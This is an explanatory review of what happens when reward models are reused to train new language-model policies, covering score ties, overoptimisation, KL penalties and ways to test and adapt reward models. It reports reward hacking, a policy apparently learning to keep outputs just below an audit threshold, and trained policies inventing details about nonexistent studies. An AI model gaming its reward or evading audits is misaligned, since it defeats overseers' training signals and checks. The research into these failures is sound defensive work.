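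Suppose a reward model gives six of eight answers a score of 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 53.6%. After GRPO rescales the scores, the top six answers each have an advantage of about 0.5, the next has −0.3 and the last has −2.6. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but doesn't learn which of the top six is best. If all eight answers had scored 0.8, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

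Ties are less of a problem for best-of-n, which would return one of the six top answers. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had judges score untrained policies' whole answers from 0 to 100, then selected the answer with the highest score. The selected answers beat a single ordinary answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 samples and 17.2 points with 40.

The training experiments compared true-or-false verdicts on checklist items with ratings from 0 to 10. They used GRPO in eight settings, which combined two small Qwen policies, two judges, and checklists for either medical or scientific questions. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniform-group rate in seven. They also led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, although chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable about 23% of the time. The advantage was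 clearer with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, where ratings led to a higher score in seven of eight comparisons.

GPT-OSS-20B was a less accurate judge with ratings in all four of its settings, measured against the combined judgements of three stronger models. Finer scores may therefore have helped training despite being less accurate. But the two formats needed different definitions of accuracy, with partial credit for near misses in ratings, so the figures are not fully comparable.

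Asking the judge to mark all checklist items in one call instead produced more ties. In the most extreme setting, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and science questions, the uniform-group rate rose from 2.6% to 33.8% and the tie rate from 26.3% to 63.6%. The trained policy's scores on the two science tests fell from 0.516 to 0.494 and from 0.558 to 0.547. The single call also made the judge less accurate in seven of the eight settings, so ties may not have caused the whole drop.

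Another of their comparisons suggests that ties alone do little damage. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers without writing an explanation, the uniform-group rate for the Qwen3-1.7B policy rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, and the tie rate doubled to 69.4%. The trained policy still did just as well, scoring 0.262 on one medical test and 0.323 on the other, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when GPT-OSS-20B wrote explanations.

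GRPO's rescaling may explain why. A group whose outputs all get the same score adds nothing to an update, but every other group still counts fully, however close its scores are. Losing 39% of the groups is then roughly like training on smaller batches, which wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction. Tiny score differences unrelated to quality may be worse than exact ties, because GRPO enlarges them and trains on them.

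## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a reused reward model?

Past a certain point in optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the policy's outputs stalls and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It also happens with reward models fitted to the policy's own outputs, but it can happen sooner with a reused one, because the target policy may already write outputs that the reward model overrates. Short training and a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves, but they help less when the reward model misjudges outputs similar to those the policy starts with. Few experiments measure overoptimisation of reused reward models directly, so part of the evidence comes from ordinary RLHF and simulated robots.

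### How errors come to dominate

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) states that optimising a policy against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives, but usually improves true quality only for an initial period.

At the start of ordinary RLHF, the policy writes outputs much like those in the preference data, so a high score usually means a good output. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the policy then begins to write outputs that were rare or absent in the data, where the labels barely constrain the scores. The reward model underrates some of these outputs and overrates others. Training makes the underrated ones less likely and the overrated ones more likely, so the reward model increasingly overrates the policy's outputs on average, even if its errors would cancel out over all possible text. Eventually most of the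 highest scores are mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

An invented example shows how much the result of optimisation depends on the starting policy. Suppose a reward model scores good outputs 1, poor outputs 0 and one kind of bad output 3, while their true values are 1, 0 and −1. Half of each policy's outputs are good. The source policy produces the overrated kind of bad output once in a thousand outputs, and the target policy once in ten. The table applies Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ.

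| λ | Source policy: overrated outputs | Source policy: true quality | Target policy: overrated outputs | Target policy: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.71 | 53% | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 0.72 | 91% | −0.82 |
| 0.25 | 85% | −0.71 | 99.8% | −1.00 |

The source policy improves until the penalty becomes weak. The target policy gets worse at every setting, although its average score rises from 0.8 to 2.0 at λ = 1.

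*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) found the same contrast using exact calculations in a small model. When the reward overrated outputs that were initially rare, true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. When the largest error was on an output that was already common, both training and selection reduced true reward from the start.

A reused reward model can also be less accurate on the policy's outputs from the start. In the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, this was true of the reward model trained only on other models' answers.

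### The fitted curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall systematically at OpenAI. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's outputs. The researchers fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each one and tracked the gold score. Two curves described the results:

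best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. α reflects how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β reflects how quickly that gain shrinks with further optimisation. Both depend on the method, the reward model's size and its training data.

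For example, in best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. A distance of 2 is a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. The gain falls to 0.75 at d = 3, or about 22,000 samples, and to zero at d = 4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is probably inaccurate very close to its start, where its slope is infinite.

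Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to outputs outside the reward model's training data, because independent, normally distributed noise in the score would slow the rise in gold reward but never reverse it. With such noise, a fixed share of each extra point of score is a real improvement. For example, longer answers may always be better in the preference data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

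Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains shrank more slowly. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both policies were GPT-3 models, so this is weak evidence about policies from another family.

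Later work has confirmed the general pattern and changed some of the details. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. This formula levels off where the 2022 curves turn down. It also implies that preference data buys room for optimisation very slowly. Doubling the useful K means squaring M, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million.

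The decline also appears with checklist rewards. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached a gold score of 31.2% on a different medical test around step 240, but the score then fell while the training reward climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Overoptimisation can also occur on some prompts while the average gold score is still rising. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on rewards computed from images and found that overall task success could rise while one kind of failure became more common.

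### Do scores stop separating answers?

If training moves a policy out of the reward model's range, the scores may become less informative as well as too high. Dou, Liu and colleagues looked for this in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (AAAI 2025). Before and after PPO, they sampled two responses from the policy to each of 1,000 training prompts and recorded the difference between the two scores.

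Before PPO, the differences in reward between responses were widely spread. Their variance shrank during training, and by the end most were close to zero. The researchers conclude that the reward model gradually lost its ability to distinguish between the policy's responses.

The responses had also become more alike, which could explain much of the change, since similar answers deserve similar scores. The paper's combined measure of similarity in wording and meaning rose from 0.04 before PPO to 0.29 after it on helpfulness prompts, and from 0.07 to 0.47 on harmlessness prompts. Even a perfect reward model's scores would differ less as the policy learned to give its best answer every time.

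Human judgements of the same pairs could separate these explanations. If people still had clear preferences after PPO but the reward model no longer matched them, the problem would be in the reward model. Anthropic's 2022 results suggest this, since its final reward model matched human preferences less often on pairs from RLHF policies than on pairs from the initial model. However, the RLHF pairs may have been harder for people to judge too.

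Smaller differences in reward, whatever their cause, lower the reward variance and so weaken the training signal. Dou and colleagues in effect measured reward variance falling during training, whereas a reused reward model's scores for the target policy's outputs can have low variance from the first step.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

The closest experimental parallel to reuse is *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), which used simulated robots and grid worlds. The researchers first trained an agent and a reward model together. The reward model learned from comparisons of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the agent trained on the updated reward. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Because they had generated the comparisons from a known true reward, they could grade both agents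 exactly.

One environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward with little effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied only how long the original agent trained while they collected the comparisons, up to 8 million steps. For each training length, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

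Longer training improved the original agent, but new agents trained with its reward model did worse. The reward models that worked best with their original agent were the worst at training a new one, so checking only the original agent would have been misleading.

McKinney and colleagues think the clips used in the comparisons explain this. With 8 million steps of training, nearly all the original agent's clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. A new agent starts with random movements, so it needs a reward that guides it from bad behaviour to good, and the longer-trained agent had supplied few clips of bad running. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing only the mix of clips. In a 10-by-10 grid world, however, longer training of the original agent did no visible harm to new ones.

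The researchers tested a different cause in a larger grid world, which had two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left it, so the comparisons included little information about the outer room. With a single network as the reward model, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning nearly zero reward. The networks had assigned high rewards to places that the original agent seldom visited, and some new agents went there. Averaging five networks reduced these mistakenly high rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

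A language model is a much better starting point than random movement, so a target policy is unlikely to fail as badly as these new agents did. But the HalfCheetah result suggests that a reward model updated many times on a strong policy's answers may be a poor guide for a weaker policy if developers discard the early comparisons. McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments are simple and that failures in larger systems may have other causes.

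A later test gave better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences to correct a flawed reward function, then trained new agents on the corrected version. The corrected function generally worked for new agents too, though the number of training steps could matter a great deal. The paper advises training a new agent for as many steps as the repair used.

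### Fourteen public reward models on two policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 public reward models work when each is reused with two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The policies generated up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 maths problems, and the true reward was whether the answer was correct.

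Their measure, γ, compares two curves of true reward against d. The curve f shows the result when the true reward picks the solution, and g shows the result when the reward model picks it:

γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f).

A γ of 0 means that the reward model picks as well as the true reward does, and a γ near 1 means that its picks bring almost no gain. γ is roughly one minus the measure that Wen and colleagues used, the share of the possible gain achieved, averaged over many strengths of optimisation. It therefore rises when the reward model is generally weak, as well as when its picks get worse under strong optimisation.

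The table shows γ for six of the reward models, and each policy's accuracy after PPO training with them.

| Reward model | γ, Mistral policy | γ, Llama policy | Mistral after PPO (%) | Llama after PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 30.2 | Not tested |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 0.54 | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
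| Beaver-7B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 26.8 | 25.6 |
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.99 | 1.02 | 26.0 | 25.2 |

A reward model that did badly on one policy usually did badly on the other. Across all 14 reward models, the two sets of γ have a rank correlation of 0.93, and the same four did best on both policies. This is encouraging for reuse, since a reward model's results on one policy seem to be a good guide to its results on another.

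This stability contrasts with the large swings between generators in PPE, perhaps because these 14 reward models range from specialised maths scorers to some that are nearly useless for maths. The order changes more in the middle of the list. GRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model built on Llama 3, drops from fifth for the Mistral policy to ninth for the Llama policy, so shared lineage gave it no advantage.

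γ also tracked the PPO results, explaining more than 70% of their variation. The stakes were much smaller there, however. With the Mistral policy, picking from 64 solutions gave anything from 26% to 56% accuracy depending on the reward model, while the PPO runs all ended between 26% and 30%. PPO used a KL penalty and low learning rates, which may have limited both the good and the harm that a reward model could do.

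Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scorings per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a substitute that needed fewer. Results on pairs like those in RewardBench's maths section, which match a human solution with one from an early version of GPT-4, explained only 3% of the variation in γ for the Mistral policy. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could separate the pairs without checking the maths. Results from comparing one right solution with nine wrong ones from various models explained 94%.

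Kim and colleagues warn against designing benchmarks purely to match γ. One design that matched it almost perfectly explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another that matched it less closely explained over 83%. That difference could be chance, because the PPO results cover only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. But γ comes from best-of-n, so there is no particular reason to expect a benchmark that matches it more closely to predict PPO results better.

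### Several rounds of training

The standard answer to overoptimisation is to stop, collect preferences on the policy's new outputs, and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds that cover a total distance d give

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4. In a single run to d = 9, the gain peaks at 1.8 at about d = 4.5, then falls to 1.1. Two rounds of 4.5 each, with a new reward model in between, gain 3.6 in total.

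*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on small models. The policy was Pythia-410M, the reward models had 70 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Most configurations were repeated with eight random seeds.

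After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from its original checkpoint each round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation.

Keeping all the old preferences worked best, probably in part because it provided more data: a fixed-size mixture of old and new preferences did only slightly better than the newest ones alone. Keeping the old reward models was less useful. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or weights was not clearly better than using the newest model, but with 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores worked almost as well as pooling all the preferences.

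The most reliable starting point for the policy in each round was the original fine-tuned checkpoint. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new. The policy's outputs had lost much of their variety, so the new reward model had few differences to reward. A developer whose policy has deteriorated under a reused reward model would therefore probably do better to return to an earlier checkpoint before trying another reward model.

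Dou and colleagues trained a policy over repeated rounds without collecting new preferences, by adapting the reward model to the policy's latest unlabelled outputs. After one round, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's on 44 of 100 harmlessness prompts. After the next three rounds, the counts were 65, 69 and 64. The gains again stopped after about three rounds.

### Does a KL penalty keep the policy safe?

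Developers can reply that they never optimise this hard, because they train briefly and penalise KL divergence to keep the policy where the scores are reliable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. The penalty helps with ordinary reward models. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO with the penalty produced a much better policy than PPO without it.

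Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without it. The two results are compatible if the run without a penalty had gone past its peak. A more recent experiment suggests that how the policy moves away from its starting point matters, as well as how far it moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. In theory, this should have had the same effect as a weaker penalty. The reward model's scores did end up similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

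The penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, shows this with the formula for the optimal policy. If two outputs were equally likely at the start, the reward model's scores alone determine which becomes more likely, and by how much. With λ = 0.05, a worse output that scores 0.2 higher becomes 55 times as likely as the better one. The penalty doesn't correct this error, because both outputs were equally likely under the starting policy.

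This limits its value for reuse. In the invented example above, the source policy at λ = 0.5 and the target policy at λ = 1 have both moved by a KL divergence of about 0.6, roughly the same as picking the best of four samples. The source policy's quality rises from 0.50 to 0.72, while the target policy's falls from 0.40 to −0.17. Something similar happened in PPE's best-of-k tests, where the answers InternLM2-7B-Reward picked from Claude 3 Haiku had become much worse by 32 samples, which is still a small KL divergence.

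A strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy can also block real improvement. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In a setting where training would have reduced the share of these wrong answers, raising the penalty weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Staying close to the starting policy helps only if its accepted answers include a smaller share of wrong ones than training would otherwise reach.

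Short training with a well-calibrated reward can work on a new policy, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a language-model judge whose stated probabilities had been calibrated without any of that policy's answers, and compared the rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 samples in each run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy had found answers the judge overrated. However, the questions had definite answers, and the medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* took more than twice as many steps to reach its peak.

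## How can a reward model be tested and adapted for a new policy?

A developer can test a reward model on outputs sampled from the target policy before training starts. No such test yet reliably predicts the trained policy's quality, so a trial training run is still the best check. Several ways of adapting a reward model have improved policies in experiments, but some require data that a developer who downloads the model may not have, such as the source policies' probabilities or a good reference answer for every prompt.

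### Counting only the errors that matter to the policy

Because some scoring errors barely affect policy-gradient training, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes harm-aware accuracy, which ignores errors on outputs that training would be unlikely to reinforce anyway. For each test prompt x, the developer samples outputs from the target policy and averages their scores to get m̄(x). The reward model passes the item if

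highest score of a rejected output < max(score of the chosen output, m̄(x)).

Harm-aware accuracy is the share of items it passes. Plain accuracy uses the same rule without m̄(x).

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen output 0.5 and the rejected one 1.2, which plain accuracy counts as an error. If the target policy's outputs average 2.0, the rejected output is below average, so harm-aware accuracy counts the item as passed. For a weaker policy whose outputs average 0.8, the rejected output is above average and the item counts as an error. The free constant C(x) doesn't affect either result because it shifts all three numbers equally.

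Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than plain accuracy, and it can become uninformative when the target policy is much better than the models that wrote the test answers. Nearly every rejected answer may then score below the policy's average, so almost any reward model would pass the test.

The paper tested the measure in its experiment with 13 reward models and four policies. For each policy, the researchers compared the reward models' accuracy with the gain in gold reward after training. They also calculated the regret from choosing the most accurate reward model:

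regret = 100 × (best gain − gain with the chosen model) / best gain.

Choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy would have led to a regret of 6% to 28%, depending on the policy.

Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gains than plain accuracy, and usually led to lower regret. The pattern was similar with other prompts, another gold reward model and a GPT judge. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the measure is at most a rough filter. A variant that gave more weight to outputs the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

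Testing a reward model on the target policy's own outputs doesn't always improve the test. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, it gave slightly better predictions for PPO but worse ones for best-of-n.

### Forecasts and trial runs

Another test compares two reward models by asking how the policy's behaviour would differ under each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample about 16 outputs per prompt from the current policy and score them with both models. For any feature of the outputs, such as length, they then calculate

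predicted change = κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score),

where κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains.

Suppose two of four outputs contain a list, and switching reward models raises their scores by 0.6 and the other two scores by 0.2. The covariance between containing a list and the change in score is 0.1, so the new reward model should lead to more lists than the old one. If all four scores rose by 0.4, the covariance would be zero.

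To test the forecasts, the researchers made eight altered copies of a reward model, which valued headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than the original did. They fixed the forecasts and then trained Qwen3-1.7B policies from six starting points. They set aside two copies that made the outputs grow out of control. For the other six, the forecasts agreed across starting points on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in the main features after 200 steps. When the researchers replaced the original reward model with three ordinary ones, the forecasts explained 66%.

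Forecasting quality is harder and requires a gold reward model. The researchers used the same method to predict how much of the reward the gold model would not support. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six altered reward models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, but by the end of training the correlation had fallen to −0.77.

This reversal also shows that short trial runs can mislead. The ranking at step 25 was nearly the opposite of the ranking at step 200, so a developer who stopped after 30 steps would have chosen badly. The three ordinary replacements kept their order throughout, which is reassuring, though three items would do so by chance one time in six. The reversal seemed to be associated with how far the policy had moved from its starting point, especially after an edit that lowered the value of a common feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend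 tracking KL divergence and repeating the forecast at a later checkpoint.

A trial run takes much more compute than a forecast. The forecasts used 3,200 outputs per starting policy and no training. At the experiment's settings, a 30-step trial needs about 15,000 outputs and a 200-step run about 102,000, plus the policy updates. The researchers estimate that a full run takes hundreds of GPU-hours. But a trial shows the combined effects of the training algorithm, the KL penalty and the reward model, if people or an independent judge grade the result.

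### Refitting the recipe on the target policy

If an existing reward model works badly, a developer can follow the advice of Malik and colleagues and train a new one with the same recipe, starting from the target policy's checkpoint. This requires access to the preference data and the policy's weights.

Some choices in the training recipe may also need retuning. Developers have usually trained reward models for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best combinations of base model and data in Malik and colleagues' benchmark tests used two passes. So did several reward models that worked well in PPO. On every base model, combining the Tulu and Skywork data gave higher average accuracy than using either alone.

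Refitting can also carry over the base model's weaknesses. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct were better at judging maths than 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama or Tulu. A developer who builds a reward model on a policy that is poor at maths may therefore get one that is poor at judging maths.

A more controlled experiment found no clear benefit when the reward model and policy shared a family. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama reward models on pairs from one pool, written in equal shares by Qwen, Llama and OLMo policies. They used less data for the Qwen reward model so that both were 79.8% accurate. They trained policies from both families with RLOO for 600 steps, using three seeds per combination. The table shows the share of the rise in reward that the gold score did not match, so lower is better.

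| Policy | Reward model from the same family | Reward model from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 41% | 43% |
| Llama | 66% | 61% |

These reward models started from the same pretrained models as the policies, not from the fine-tuned policies, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from starting from a policy's exact checkpoint.

### Collecting new judgements

The most direct way to adapt a reward model to a new policy is to train it on preferences over that policy's outputs, which no one had judged before. The developer samples pairs from the policy, has people or a strong model label them, and fits the reward model to the old and new pairs together. In the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, reward models fitted to more of the policy's own pairs judged its outputs more accurately. The new labels cost money and become outdated, because the policy's outputs start to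 change as soon as training resumes.

Changing the reward model partway through training can also help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took policies that had trained for 600 steps against a reward model fitted to 3,000 pairs and switched them to one of three others, fitted to 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. All three switches led to higher gold reward than continuing with the original reward model. The smallest improvement came from a Llama-based reward model that was about as accurate as the original. It plausibly helped because the policy had not yet learned to exploit its particular errors.

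Auditing some outputs is another way to add new judgements. Wang, Du and colleagues audited a random sample, replacing the ordinary reward with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the ordinary reward had been far too high. Rare audits with large penalties were barely better than no audits. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20%, while shrinking the penalty to keep its expected value the same, increased the policy's win rate with outside judges by about 4 points.

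The researchers also tried auditing only suspicious outputs, but this worked no better per audit than random checks. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the audit threshold, a first sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits.

A run of 600 steps produced about 307,000 outputs, so auditing 2% of them requires about 6,000 gold scores, and auditing 20% requires about 61,000. Collecting that many scores is expensive with human raters but may be practical with a judge that is too slow to score every output.

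### Reweighting old judgements

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get the benefit of fresh preferences without new labels. They refit the reward model on the old pairs but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The loss on each pair is multiplied by

w = [π(chosen | x) · π(rejected | x)] / [π_source(chosen | x) · π_source(rejected | x)],

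where π is the target policy. If the target is twice as likely as the source to write the chosen output and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 6. With unlimited data, the reweighted loss has the same minimum as a loss on labelled pairs from the target policy.

With limited data, the weights can become extreme. If the target policy gives every token a 5% higher probability than the source does, a pair of 200-token outputs gets a weight of about 300 million. A few such pairs would dominate the fit. The researchers add some of the target's probability to the denominator of each weight, which caps it at 10, and then raise the result to the power of 0.001. These changes keep the fit stable but remove most of the correction. A pair that the target is a million times less likely to write than the source still has almost 99% of the weight it would have without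 any correction.

The method trains the policy in stages, with a newly reweighted reward model for each stage after the first. The table shows how often the trained policy's output scored higher than a reference answer under a gold reward model.

| Task and policy | PPO (%) | Three stages with reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
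| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Much of this gain may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues also measure the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. That change alone, which leaves the reward model as it is, raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% in a single-seed comparison on summaries. The full method reached 71.7%, so the KL change accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

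The method is harder to apply when a reward model is reused. It requires the source policy's probability for every output in the preference data, and public datasets often mix outputs from many models, some of which don't have probabilities available. The weights would also be more extreme for an unrelated target policy than in these experiments, where the target was trained from the source. Reweighting also can't add information about a kind of output that is missing from the old data.

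### Giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, a method that adapts an existing reward model during training. An ordinary reward model processes the text and converts a final internal vector into a score. R2M adds a small attention module that combines this vector with the policy's hidden states, which are its internal activations as it processes the same text. The module's influence grows as training proceeds.

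After each policy update, R2M trains the new module and the scoring layer but leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged. It needs no new labels because it treats the highest-scoring output in each group as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A second term in the loss spreads the scores further apart.

The researchers used a Skywork reward model built on Llama to train a Llama policy and a smaller Qwen one. With RLOO, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5% for Llama and from 21.9% to 24.8% for Qwen. Tests on the Llama policy show where the gain came from:

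| Reward model used with RLOO | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4 |
| New module added but never trained | 24.4 |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4 |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0 |
| Full R2M | 34.5 |

The hidden states clearly helped, but only after the module had learned to use them. The extra cost in time and memory was small.

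The method's weak point is that the reward model trains on labels it made itself. If the policy produces an output that the reward model overrates, that output is labelled as the preferred one, and the update reinforces the mistake. This didn't dominate in the dialogue runs, where the reward model's accuracy on a separate set of labelled pairs rose from 72.3% to about 78%. But those runs used only 51,200 sampled outputs, and longer training would give the policy more chances to produce overrated outputs. R2M also requires direct access to the policy's activations.

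### Scoring closeness to a reference answer

A reward model might also transfer better if it learned to compare policies before it learned preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model, POLAR, which takes a prompt, a reference output and a candidate output, and scores how close the candidate is to the reference.

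In pre-training, POLAR sees two outputs from policy A and one from policy B, drawn from a large and varied collection of language models. With one of A's outputs as the reference, it learns to score A's other output above B's:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁)).

This needs no human labels, because the developers know which model wrote each output. A second stage teaches POLAR which differences people care about. Annotators rank three outputs from one policy. The best becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

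The researchers trained four policies with PPO and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. POLAR has 7 billion parameters.

| Policy | Before training | With Skywork-Reward-27B | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

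Training with one reward model, POLAR, gave the best results for policies from three families, which is encouraging for reuse. But POLAR had a reference answer for every training prompt, and the other reward models did not. The InternLM3 policy reached 59.7 when trained with an ordinary reward model fitted to the same human rankings. Adding references raised this to 60.8, and adding pre-training as well raised it to 63.2. Pre-training accounts for a little over a third of POLAR's total gain on that policy.

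The references alone don't explain the results. When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned three of the policies directly on the same reference answers, the InternLM3 and smaller Qwen policies didn't improve, and the larger Qwen policy reached only 65.8.

POLAR depends on good references. When a prompt has many good answers, it may give a low score to a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference. Few developers could repeat the pre-training, so most would download POLAR and fine-tune it on a small set of ranked outputs.

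### Combining several reward models

Averaging several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this with a standard formula. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

If the errors of five reward models each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging the models' scores reduces the error variance to 0.6σ². Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ². The models all share the error that remains at that limit, so disagreement between them doesn't reveal it.

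In a controlled test, Afrin and Shihab had five judges pick from 32 answers to each school maths problem, written by a very small language model. With their scores combined, the judges picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than they did individually, with an interval of 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average, and the choice of method mattered much less than the weaknesses the judges shared. The average picked a right answer on only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had one among the 32.

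In policy training, however, Wang, Du and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models from different families led to lower judged quality than training with no audits. Their other tests show a kind of error that an ensemble can't fix. Neither the Qwen nor the Llama reward model gave lower scores to answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion, even though the gold score for such answers was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Some other errors differed between the two models. Policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent things such as studies, towns and companies in response to at least 97% of test questions, while those trained with the Llama one often avoided answering factual questions.

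Wolf and colleagues point out that ensembles also increase the time and memory needed for training. In their experiments with repeated RLHF, different ways of combining reward models performed similarly, so they suggest choosing the one that needs the least time and memory.

### Matching the test and the repair to the use

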